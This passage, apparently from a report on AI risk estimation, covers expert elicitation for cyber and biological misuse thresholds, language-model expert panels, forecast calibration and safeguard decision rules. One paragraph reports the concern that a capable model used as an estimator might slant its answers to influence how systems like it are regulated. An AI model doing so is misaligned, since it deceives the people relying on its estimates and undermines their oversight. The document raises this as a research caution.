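The two groups disagreed about what a model's solving a task implies about how much it would help criminals. Members of Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a model that could solve hard tasks would help them a lot. Group B considered the tasks isolated puzzles, unlike real malware development, which involves many connected problems. Its members also thought that few criminals would know how to use a model effectively. Murray and colleagues conclude that building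 more capture-the-flag tasks would not settle this disagreement. They recommend more direct measurements, such as uplift studies, which compare what people can do with and without a model.

Discussion brought experts closer together within each group. On the fourth task, the range of Group A's estimates narrowed from 40% to 60% in the first round to 55% to 60% in the second. With only one group, the organisers could easily have mistaken this convergence for a reliable answer. On the hardest task, they would have reported either 72%, from three experts within five points of one another, or 38%, from two who agreed exactly. Pooling all five gives a mean of 58% but a median of 70%, and the median is that high only because more of Group A's members remained.

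The format probably also encouraged anchoring. Experts started from the 25% baseline and saw the tasks in order of difficulty, and some later told the organisers they had felt drawn to raise their estimate with each task. Part of the increase down each column may come from that order. Repeating the study with the tasks shuffled could show how much.

Other problems came from the wording. Participants asked how well the company was defended, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the task every time or only once. They also noted that a task may take people a long time because it is tedious. This may be why Group A gave a lower figure for Unbreakable than for Network Tools.

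### Five levels of ability

SaferAI's December 2025 methodology settles one of these ambiguities by defining a model's hardest task as one that the model solves more than nine times out of ten, along with all easier tasks, while usually failing harder ones. Murray and colleagues aim for about five such levels of ability for each quantity in the risk model. At each level, the experts consider what else a model with that ability could probably do, then answer IDEA's four questions. Their answers give a curve linking benchmark performance to the quantity, so evaluators can look up a new model's score on it without convening the experts again.

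The main appeal of that curve for judging thresholds is that it can include abilities no model has yet shown. But the points for those abilities are forecasts, and a smooth line through all five points makes the forecasts look as well supported as the rest. The curve also stops at the benchmark's hardest task. To cover a model that solves every task, evaluators have to extrapolate from final points that are already extrapolations.

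The experts also get training in forecasting, and skilled forecasters question their reasoning during the discussion. To save effort, the experts don't estimate steps that already succeed more than 85% of the time without AI, because a model's help with such a step could raise the overall chance of success by a factor of at most 1.18.

Murray and colleagues also checked whether the people who review their starting figures accept them without scrutiny. Before sending twelve probabilities to one cybersecurity expert, they replaced three with false figures and false reasons. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but a reviewer who noticed only 37% of false figures would have a 5% chance of catching all three.

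### Where the experts disagreed

The full application, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), covers nine kinds of attack, from simple phishing to espionage by states. Human experts estimated the effect of AI on only one of them, ransomware attacks on small companies. Murray and colleagues approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. The risk model contained ten quantities, such as the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance that each step succeeds and the damage per attack. Each expert had to estimate every quantity at five levels of ability, which made 50 estimates per round, each with four numbers and a written reason.

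The study used Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench is a set of 40 real software flaws from programs that pay people to report them. The study's main results compare three situations.

| Situation | Ability on the benchmarks | Position in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Can't solve even the easiest task | Describes attacks with little or no help from AI |
| State of the art | About 55% of Cybench, 12.5% of BountyBench | Models had reached it |
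| Saturation | Every task in both | Beyond any model |

These labels are a year old, and models have since become much better at cyber tasks, so the third row may no longer be hypothetical for both benchmarks. Even in the second row, only the benchmark scores were within the tested range. The experts still had to extrapolate from the benchmark tasks to real attacks.

Experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as how many people would attempt an attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark task became harder, while their disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. The study's summary presents the growth as a general finding, but the detailed results show it only for quantities.

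Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the difference may be partly an artefact, because a probability cannot exceed 100% while a number of attackers has no upper limit. If a step already succeeds 70% of the time, two experts who both expect AI to help can differ by at most 30 points. The pilot started from 25%, which left room for a much larger gap, and one appeared on the harder tasks. The pilot's experts had also talked in separate groups, while the nine in the later study heard the same discussion. The two studies give no reason to expect experts to agree as much about untested abilities as about those that models have already shown, but they don't establish that experts always disagree more about untested ones.

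The experts' own stated uncertainty shows a clearer pattern. When Murray and colleagues combined all ten quantities into an estimate of yearly damage, the distribution's tail grew longer at each level of ability. This fits what the experts said about the difficulty of judging a model that doesn't exist. The tail was long enough to pull the mean above the middle half of the estimates. Suppose, for example, that eight experts expect damage to double and a ninth expects it to grow a hundredfold. The median is a doubling, but the ninth expert raises the mean to almost a thirteenfold increase.

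Murray and colleagues also tested whether experts give wider intervals when they disagree with the group. An expert far from the group's average has some reason to do so, unless they know something the others don't. For each expert, the study measured the correlation between interval width and distance from the average. The correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts adjusted a great deal and others hardly at all. This tests only consistency, since the whole group could be wrong.

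Some individual answers were also odd. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently without noticing the baseline, and another gave the same estimate for all five levels. A formal procedure at least makes such answers visible, whereas in a meeting they might have passed as a general impression that AI does not help much.

Murray and colleagues gave all nine experts equal weight when combining their answers. They modelled the whole attack with one expert's figures at a time, which avoids the error of first averaging the experts' figures at each step. They advise against using the exact figures for decisions and regard the results as a starting point for others to criticise.

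### Language models in place of experts

Human experts produced the estimates for only one of the nine attacks because few people know both AI and cybersecurity well and are willing to spend weeks on such a study. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues asked a language model to play the experts.

In their work on safety cases, Barrett and colleagues had used a version of the Delphi method that gave a language model 50 brief expert profiles, such as an economist who specialises in macroeconomics. Murray and colleagues report that the variety improved the model's predictions. SaferAI replaced these with five detailed profiles of cybersecurity specialists, including a "red team operator" experienced in testing large companies' defences. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered once in each role. A second round made little difference to the quality of the estimates, so the cyber study used only one round.

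The cyber study directly compared its language-model panel with human experts on the ransomware scenario. The panel's probability estimates were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Because these differences multiplied, the increase in total damage that the experts expected was in some cases more than ten times the panel's estimate.

The panel was also least useful for hypothetical abilities, where the evaluators most needed its help. Human experts became more uncertain as they moved from existing to hypothetical abilities, but the panel's uncertainty followed no clear pattern and was lowest for the state of the art. Its estimates sometimes fell when the AI in the scenario became more capable, even though the instructions had ruled this out.

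Its narrow intervals even made AI appear to reduce some risks. Murray and colleagues calculated the mean of each number from its lowest value a, most likely value m and highest value b:

mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

If a group makes between 1 and 30 attacks a year, most likely 2, the mean is 6.5. If the panel leaves the most likely value at 2 but lowers the maximum to 5, the mean falls by almost two thirds, to 2.3, although nobody has given a reason why AI would make attacks rarer. Murray and colleagues think this effect and the panel's view that current AI tools could hinder skilled attackers both contributed to a fall in estimated risk for espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies.

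### Agreement on questions with known answers

Lorenz and Fritz tested such panels more systematically. They used GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, each in five expert roles, and began with quantities they could check. They removed one score at a time from the published results of three cybersecurity benchmarks and asked the panel to estimate it from the remaining scores and descriptions of the AI agents. The correlation between estimated and true scores was between 0.87 and 0.95, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

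Part of this success required little expertise. BountyBench reports separate scores for finding, exploiting and repairing flaws, and an average of the other agents' scores on the same type of task correlated at 0.79 with the actual scores. On Cybench, where each agent has only one overall score, the panels did no better than chance until Lorenz and Fritz gave them information about the agents and the test. The correlation then rose above 0.85, mostly because of the descriptions of the agents. The panels evidently made sensible use of knowledge about which AI systems were stronger.

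A high correlation does not by itself show that the estimates are accurate. If the true scores were 10%, 20% and 30%, estimates of 40%, 50% and 60% would correlate perfectly with them. The published estimates were also close to the true values. But Lorenz and Fritz were testing whether a panel can estimate missing benchmark scores. Their results don't show how well a panel would judge what such scores mean for real attacks.

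Lorenz and Fritz accept this, and treat accuracy on checkable quantities and sensitivity to evidence as necessary but not sufficient to validate a panel. As further support, they repeated SaferAI's pilot with their own panels. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from Group A's by 5 percentage points on average, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6 points.

That comparison is weaker than it sounds. If GPT-5.1 was 5 points from Group A, it must have been at least 11.6 points from Group B on average, and nobody knows which group was right. Claude Opus 4.1 gave higher estimates than either group, whereas the estimates from SaferAI's own panel, which also used a Claude model, were closer to those of its more cautious human experts. An organiser could therefore get a high or low estimate by choosing a different language model or prompt, perhaps without realising it.

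The roles may not add much diversity either. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced the five specialists with five copies of one skilled forecaster, the estimates changed by only 2 to 3 points. Five answers from one language model probably share most of their errors, so a narrow spread between them is poor evidence that the answer is certain. For models of known ability, SaferAI found that switching between the two benchmarks changed its panel's estimates by no more than 3.6 points, but this consistency does not show that the estimates are accurate.

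Lorenz and Fritz estimate that a language-model panel costs about a thousandth as much as a human study and takes minutes instead of months. Organisers can also remove one piece of evidence and ask the same panel again to see how much its estimate depended on that evidence. They can't do this with people, who remember their first answer. A language-model panel can therefore help identify which assumptions matter, even if nobody should trust its final figure for a capability threshold.

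### What worries the people who build these models

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop with 22 specialists on quantitative models of AI risk. Several co-authors are SaferAI researchers, so the doubts in the report come partly from people who use these methods.

Using a language model to help estimate how dangerous language models are risks circularity, because its mistakes may be related to the behaviour under study. A capable system might also recognise that its answers affect how people regulate systems like it, and slant them accordingly. Jackson and colleagues add that a language model's estimates reflect its training data, which cover familiar situations better than new ones. Officials may also be less willing to act on these estimates than on those of human experts, even when both are equally accurate. The report recommends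 combining estimates from language models and human experts, and keeping people in charge.

Skilled general forecasters could ease the shortage of human specialists, but participants were unsure whether such forecasters could judge a highly technical question, such as how much a given ability helps with one step of a cyber attack. Experts of any kind also struggle to give informed answers without evidence such as test results or reports of real incidents.

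Jackson and colleagues think the use of expert elicitation is growing partly to make up for weak evaluations. The danger is that people will treat an estimate as a substitute for better measurements because it comes from a careful procedure, with an interval and a written record. In SaferAI's pilot, the organisers would have learned more from a study of real criminals' abilities with and without a model than from another ten experts.

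It is also hard to check whether the experts were right. Some forecasts about AI can be checked within a year or two, as in the Forecasting Research Institute's biology studies. But the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened, and the models are meant to help prevent them, so there is no record to compare them with, as insurers compare a flood model with decades of floods. Jackson and colleagues suggest partial checks in the meantime, such as varying each input to see whether the conclusion changes. If the result hardly depends on an input, the experts' errors about it do little harm, and if it depends heavily on one they could only guess, the organisers know where they need better evidence.

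## How stated confidence has compared with outcomes

A panel can follow a careful procedure and still be wrong, so its stated probabilities need to be compared with what happened. Calibration is how closely the two match. A forecaster who gives 90% to each of 100 events is well calibrated at that level if about 90 of them happen. Ten forecasts show very little, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 90% to each of ten independent events will see three or more of them fail to happen about 7% of the time.

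The Brier score grades each forecast separately:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance that a model will pass a test:

- If the model passes, the score is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01.
- If the model fails, the score is (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81.

A forecaster who answers 50% to every question always gets a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). If half of the events happen, that forecaster is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which ones will. A forecaster who says 90% for half of the events and 10% for the rest is just as well calibrated if the events happen at those rates, and scores 0.09 on average.

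### Why verdicts on thresholds seldom get a score

Anyone can check a forecast that a model will score above 50% on a benchmark by a certain date by looking up the score, but a judgement that a model is below a capability threshold is seldom settled. The wording may not specify what would count as crossing the threshold. If a developer adds safeguards and no attack follows, the model may have been harmless or the safeguards may have worked. Any later verdict is usually another judgement by the same company, as when OpenAI concluded that Astra met its Critical threshold.

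Forecasts of rare disasters can be checked against outcomes, but the evidence accumulates far too slowly. Suppose one expert puts the yearly risk of a major epidemic at 0.3% and another puts it at 1.5%. A year without an epidemic favours the first expert by a factor of 0.997/0.985, or about 1.01. Shifting the odds tenfold in the first expert's favour would take about 190 such years.

Some organisers make a forecasting question resolvable by letting people decide the answer. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and skilled forecasters, including through a regular panel on AI. Its report *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* includes a spring 2026 question about artificial general intelligence, defined in terms of outperforming top professionals at almost all non-physical work. The question asked for the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel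 would agree that such a system exists. The median expert said 80%. But the score on such a question will show how well people predict the panel's opinion. The answers are also easy to misreport. An earlier report from the institute gave 23% as the probability of a rapid-progress scenario by 2030, when it was the average answer to a question about what share of panellists would choose that scenario. The institute later corrected the text.

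Conditional forecasts have a further weakness, because nobody can score them unless the condition comes true. This applies to a pilot survey with the institute, in which METR (2025) asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) how far AI progress would accelerate after various hypothetical results. METR wanted to know what to conclude from scores on its evaluations of AI research ability.

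The forecasting questions that have resolved are an unrepresentative sample. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed forecasts that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019. By June 2023, only 69 of the 111 questions had an unambiguous answer. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that the resolved questions on ForecastBench, a public ranking of forecasting ability, are mostly those with the shortest time horizons. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, warn that a forecaster can be well calibrated on short, precise questions but badly calibrated on long, vague ones. Judgements about capability thresholds are often vague, even for existing models.

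### Forecasts of test scores

Among AI forecasts whose outcomes are known, the best-known errors are underestimates of how quickly test scores would rise. An early example is a contest that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned in 2021 and later discussed in *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (2022). Forecasters predicted the best score on four benchmarks in June of each year from 2022 to 2025. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the best model in 2021 scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected 21% by 2023 and 52% by 2025. Steinhardt thought this was remarkably fast, but a model reached 50.3% by June 2022.

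On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, the forecast for 2022 was 57% and the result was about 68%. This result and the one before it were far out in the tails of the forecasters' distributions, so the forecasts were overconfident as well as too low. Some of the overconfidence may have come from the software, which limited how wide a distribution a forecaster could enter. The results on the other two benchmarks, which tested image and video recognition, were less surprising.

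The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, which included 169 experts and superforecasters, produced similar errors. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to resolve. Four of those 38 concerned AI tests.

| Outcome | Probability from AI experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
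| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Treated as four yes-or-no questions, these probabilities give average Brier scores of about 0.58 for the experts and 0.82 for the superforecasters. Both are worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% each time. But all four events happened, and scoring only events that happened always favours whoever gives higher probabilities.

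The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 biology study concerns something closer to a capability threshold. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters when an AI model would outperform the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory problems. Most participants expected this after 2030. According to the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 had already matched top virologists by April 2025, within months of the survey. The institute also thinks models had probably reached a second capability in the study, strong performance on long-form questions about biological threats.

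Like the specialists in biology, the Forecasting Research Institute's regular AI panel underestimated AI. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports the panel's late-2025 forecasts of the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

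That miss was smaller than it looks. As a reader of the institute's post noted, the test set contained 15 problems, so GPT-5.2's 33% score means it solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. With so few problems, a 95% interval for GPT-5.2's underlying success rate runs from about 12% to 62%. The forecast was still wrong, because the question asked for the best score on record. Forecasting a record differs from judging what a model can do, because the forecaster has to allow for lucky results as well as progress.

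The panel's forecast about time horizons may never get a fair test. In April and May 2026, the institute asked how long the best 80% time horizon would be by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 hours for superforecasters. While the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The measured record had risen in less than a month by about as much as the panel expected in eight. If METR adds no further models, the question will resolve close to the forecast, which could then look accurate because the measuring stopped.

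The same panel also forecast when a model would reach an 8-hour time horizon at 80% reliability. The median forecast was 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters. Getting from 3.1 to 8 hours takes about 1.4 doublings, or half a year at the 131-day doubling time that METR found for its 50% horizons since 2023. The panel was therefore expecting a sharp slowdown, measurement problems, or slower growth in the 80% horizon than in the 50% one.

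### A forecast of real-world effect

There is far less evidence about forecasts of what AI enables people to do. The most useful case is a randomised trial by the nonprofit Active Site, because the institute collected forecasts before anyone knew the result. The trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. They worked without guidance for eight weeks in summer 2025 on laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. Half could use the internet but no AI tools, and the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off.

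Five of the 76 people in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, compared with four of the 77 who had AI models (5.2%). Their models included o3, which had matched top virologists on the troubleshooting test a few months earlier.

For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict these percentages. Hong and colleagues had also made their own assumptions when deciding how many participants to recruit.

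| Median forecast or assumption | Internet only | Internet and AI models | Second figure divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Hong and colleagues, before the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The superforecasters came closest, the virologists did worst and the biosecurity experts were in between. Parry and colleagues caution that the groups were small. They found no statistically significant difference between groups, although the order stayed the same in more than 75% of the simulated samples they drew from the forecasts.

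The ranking also depends on what is being predicted. The virologists greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed, but their medians implied the smallest proportional benefit from AI, a ratio of 1.3. Hong and colleagues later combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The virologists' ratio was the closest to that estimate. A developer whose threshold depends on how much a model adds to a novice's ability would care more about the ratio than about the absolute rates.

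The median forecast of 27% for the AI group was clearly too high, since four successes among 77 people are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 13%. But the trial does not rule out the forecasters' estimate of how much AI would help. Their medians implied that the AI group would succeed 2.3 times as often as the internet group, and the interval for that ratio on the core tasks runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If the forecasters had kept their ratio and known the internet group's actual result, they would have predicted about 15% for the AI group. More than half of their error for that group therefore came from overestimating what novices could do without AI.

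Too few people finished the trial for it to settle much about AI. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Their other results modestly favour the AI group, which did better at growing cells (69% against 55%) and had more members reach 21 of the 22 tracked intermediate steps. Some of the planning errors were underestimates, since novices without AI were much better at growing cells than Hong and colleagues had expected.

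The participants' experience helps explain why an excellent test score led to so little practical benefit. Experts write the test questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong. Models often gave incorrect sequences and reagents for one of the core tasks. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Better training for the participants might have produced a larger effect, so Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case. The result also comes from mid-2025 models, which newer models have since surpassed.

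Sarma and colleagues describe a METR trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. This is one of the trials behind METR's doubts about Anthropic's staff survey.

### What people did with the results

The biology study also included a conditional forecast whose condition came true. Its median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if a model matched the best team of virologists by early 2026. The estimate was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a living virus, but 0.4% if companies and governments also adopted strong safeguards.

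By the time Parry and colleagues ran their survey, o3 had matched the virologists. If experts had reacted as the earlier panel said it would, the median forecast should have been near 1.5%. It was 0.3%, even though the new question also counted outbreaks that caused a trillion dollars of damage. The two panels had different members, so the gap does not prove that anyone failed to react as they had said they would. The second panel may always have been less worried, or a test may seem a weaker sign of danger once a model has passed it and nothing terrible has followed. An evaluator who plans to rely on conditional forecasts should ask the same people again once the condition is met.

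Parry and colleagues went back to their forecasters. Of the 65 who replied three months later, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk after learning the trial's result, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their opinions also became much more alike, partly because they had seen one another's forecasts.

As in SaferAI's pilot, the forecasters' agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. The middle half of them expected between 6% and 7.5% of the AI group to succeed if the trial were repeated with 2026 models. In a group of 77, only a result of exactly five successes would fall within that range. Even if the true success rate were 7%, that would happen about 18% of the time. Each forecaster may still have given a suitably wide interval around their own estimate.

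### Whether the record supports a correction

In the test-score forecasts described above, forecasters underestimated progress on all six tests: MATH, MMLU, QuALITY, the Mathematical Olympiad, the virology test and LiveCodeBench Pro. If the errors had been independent and equally likely to go either way, all six would have gone in the same direction only about 3% of the time. But past errors don't give a rule such as "expect AI to reach any level three years earlier than experts say".

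The six results were far from independent. MATH and MMLU appear in both Steinhardt's contest and the 2022 tournament, and all six depended on the same rapid improvement in language models. The earlier correction for correlated opinions also applies to correlated outcomes. With a correlation of 0.5, six errors provide about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. Even two independent errors would be in the same direction half of the time by chance.

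The list is also selective, since surprising misses attract more attention than good forecasts. Prieto refers to an earlier analysis of 64 resolved AI questions that found weak and inconclusive signs of the opposite bias, towards expecting faster progress than occurred. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the combined forecast in a survey about 2025 was roughly right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue growth and too high on public attention to AI. Those forecasters had followed AI closely and were predicting only a year ahead.

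It still seems reasonable for forecasters who expect a benchmark score in several years to put somewhat more probability on the next year or two, and to widen their intervals mainly toward earlier dates. Moving every forecast earlier by a fixed number of years would be falsely precise. In the 2022 tournament, extending the current trend did at least as well as the participants' combined forecast, so checking a panel's forecast against the trend may be a better safeguard than any correction factor.

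There is too little evidence to determine how much to correct estimates of AI's real-world effects. The laboratory trial and the programming trial both found less benefit than people believed, but they measured different things in different groups. Participants in the 2022 tournament also overestimated progress in the physical world, which gives some indirect support. Their median forecasts for carbon dioxide captured from the air in 2024 were at least 32 times the actual amount. However, carbon capture depends on construction and finance, and has little to do with whether a model can guide a novice through an experiment. The ratio of 5.2% to 27% comes from a single trial, which is too little evidence to justify multiplying other estimates of AI's effect by it.

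The two kinds of error can also offset each other. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that a model will pass a proxy test this year, and a 50% chance that a model which passes can do the dangerous task. If only models that pass the test can do the task, the chance that a model crosses the threshold this year is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%. Now suppose that better figures would have been 90% and 10%, which gives 9%. The forecaster's conclusion was almost right even though both inputs were badly wrong. If the forecaster corrects only the first input, the estimate jumps to 45%. A correction based on benchmark forecasts can therefore make a threshold judgement much worse when nobody has checked whether models that pass the test can do the dangerous task.

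### Does a bad benchmark forecast discredit a threshold judgement?

A forecaster's large errors about benchmarks are some reason to give less weight to their views on thresholds. A forecaster who gave a 2% chance to an event that happened three years later was probably too sure about the pace of AI, and may be too sure about other questions that depend on it.

In a limited check using the 2022 tournament, the institute compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their views on long-term risks and found correlations close to zero. Accurate and inaccurate forecasters held much the same range of opinions, so giving more weight to the accurate ones would have barely changed the group's answer. In the survey about the laboratory trial, the 15 most accurate forecasters gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for all respondents, a small difference given how widely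 individuals disagreed.

These comparisons leave open whether short-term accuracy is a useful guide to long-term accuracy. Nobody knows yet whose long-term views are right, and the next group of tournament questions won't resolve until 2030. The participants were also fairly similar in skill, which would make a correlation hard to detect. Only 0.18 standard deviations separated the most accurate group from the least accurate.

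The superforecasters' record shows the risk of judging forecasters by one kind of question. As a group, they did worse than AI experts on the four AI tests and best on the laboratory trial. A habit of expecting little change could explain both results, because it makes forecasts less accurate when a technology advances quickly and more accurate when it disappoints, however well the forecaster understands the subject. Distinguishing this habit from skill would require the same people to answer a full set of questions, including some where the change turned out to be large and some where it was small.

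It is more useful to check whether the threshold judgement depended on the failed forecast. An expert may have argued in 2024 that models would pose little biological danger before 2030 because none would match virologists on the troubleshooting test until then. That argument failed in April 2025, so the expert would need a new one. Another expert may have expected the same late date but argued that a model able to pass the test would still do little to help novices in a laboratory. The forecasting error does not refute that argument, and the trial offers it some support, at least for novices using the models of mid-2025.

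## What decisions such statements can support

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not act on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They do not object to such forecasts as research, and they accept that companies may find them useful. But they argue that a government owes people reasons they can examine when it restricts what they may do, and that a probability with no method behind it does not meet that standard.

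### The case against extinction forecasts

Narayanan and Kapoor see three ways to persuade a sceptic of a probability, and claim that all of them fail for extinction.

A forecaster can generalise from a reference class, a set of past cases similar to the new one. Insurers do this with records of similar drivers. People forecasting human extinction from AI have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor object that these cases provide no information about whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

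A forecaster can also deduce a probability from an accepted theory. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can model how their frequency falls with size, so they can estimate the risk from impacts larger than any on record. For AI, the unknowns are technological progress and governance, which nobody knows how to model this way.

The remaining source of probabilities is personal judgement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A forecaster's record on other questions is little help in choosing whom to trust, because it is almost no evidence of skill with rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives a probability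 below 1%. It would take about a trillion forecasts to tell them apart by their Brier scores.

### What carries over to capability thresholds

The lack of a reference class is only partly a problem for thresholds. Test results from many earlier models are reasonable precedents for the next model's score. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves consider forecasts of AI milestones more achievable, and would count a good record on them as evidence of skill. But there are far fewer precedents for the step from a score to a dangerous act in the real world.

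The objection about theory applies almost entirely. METR's time horizon trend and the asteroid curve both extend a pattern from observed cases to unobserved ones, but no physical law explains why time horizons should keep doubling.

Judgements about capability thresholds are hard to score mainly because it seldom becomes clear whether they were right. The rarity of the events matters much less, because evaluators often have to distinguish credences such as 20% and 40%, not one in a hundred and one in a million. If the true chance of each event were 40%, about 65 independent outcomes would give a 95% chance that a forecaster who always said 40% would outscore one who always said 20%.

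Wording these statements so that they can be clearly judged true or false can make them meaningless. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about whether machines will match human intelligence before 2040, which had a combined forecast of 96%. They agreed with the forecast but thought it had little bearing on policy, because the question defined intelligence by performance on graduate exams.

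A more general reply is that people who refuse to state a probability still make a judgement about it, but don't disclose it. A developer that releases a model without a safeguard, or a government that declines to require one, is acting as though the chance of the model crossing the threshold were too low to justify the safeguard. One reader of the essay added that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their own claim that restricting AI would probably increase it. The two recommend policies that help across a range of risk estimates, even if the risk is negligible. The reader agreed, but asked that the policies also help if the risk is high.

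Leaving out numbers doesn't avoid the problem of judging AI capabilities beyond what has been tested. Stating a number lets other people see which decision follows from it and dispute the inputs, though this doesn't give a made-up number any authority.

### A rule for adopting a safeguard

Suppose a safeguard costs c and prevents an expected loss L if the model has crossed the threshold. If the model has not crossed it, the safeguard achieves nothing. With p as the probability of a crossing, the safeguard is worth adopting when

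p × L > c, or equivalently p > c/L

A safeguard that costs $20 million and would prevent a loss of $100 million is worth adopting if the probability of crossing the capability threshold exceeds 20%. If it would prevent only half of the loss, the cut-off rises to 40%.

The cut-off also depends on who can use the model. Anterola and colleagues multiply expected harm by an exposure factor, which is 1 when the public uses the model through the developer's servers, lower when only trusted users have access, and possibly higher when anyone can download the weights. If limiting access cut the factor to a quarter, the safeguard would prevent a loss of only $25 million and the cut-off would be 80%. The same credence can therefore justify a safeguard for a public release but not for a restricted one.

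L is hard to estimate because crossing a threshold does not make a disaster certain. Suppose the disaster would cost $100 billion. If the probability that a crossing leads to it is 0.1%, L is $100 million. If the probability is 1%, L is $1 billion and the cut-off falls from 20% to 2%. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to estimates of rare events therefore applies to estimating L, even when the credence in a crossing is moderate and well supported.

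Data on past harm narrow the range of estimates only somewhat. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to propose a figure.

The rule also breaks down if the loss is treated as practically infinite, as some people treat extinction. The cut-off then falls to almost zero, so even a tiny probability would justify any measure. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a minute chance of eternal happiness makes it rational to believe in God. The rule is most useful when the loss is finite, the safeguard is moderately expensive and evidence could move the probability across the cut-off.

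### When the cut-off lies between the bounds

In the earlier example of belief and plausibility, the evidence put the probability of a crossing between 10% and 40%. A cut-off of 20% falls inside that range, so the rule gives no answer. The developer has several ways to proceed.

It can use the upper bound and adopt the safeguard. This protects against the worst case the evidence allows but ignores everything else. Bounds of 0.1% and 21% would lead to the same decision, although most of that range favours leaving the safeguard out.

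A less extreme rule is to pick the choice whose largest possible mistake is smaller. If the true probability is 10%, adopting the safeguard costs $20 million to prevent an expected loss of $10 million, so the developer wastes $10 million. If it is 40%, going without the safeguard saves $20 million but leaves an expected loss of $40 million, so the developer is $20 million worse off. The second mistake is larger, so the rule favours the safeguard. It favours adoption whenever the midpoint of the bounds is above the cut-off. The midpoint is 25% here, and about 11% for the bounds of 0.1% and 21%.

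The developer can also settle on a single best estimate, but the decision may then depend on how that estimate is calculated. Dividing the undecided evidence equally between the two sides gives 25%, which favours using the safeguard, while dividing it in proportion to the evidence already assigned to each side gives 14%, which favours going without it.

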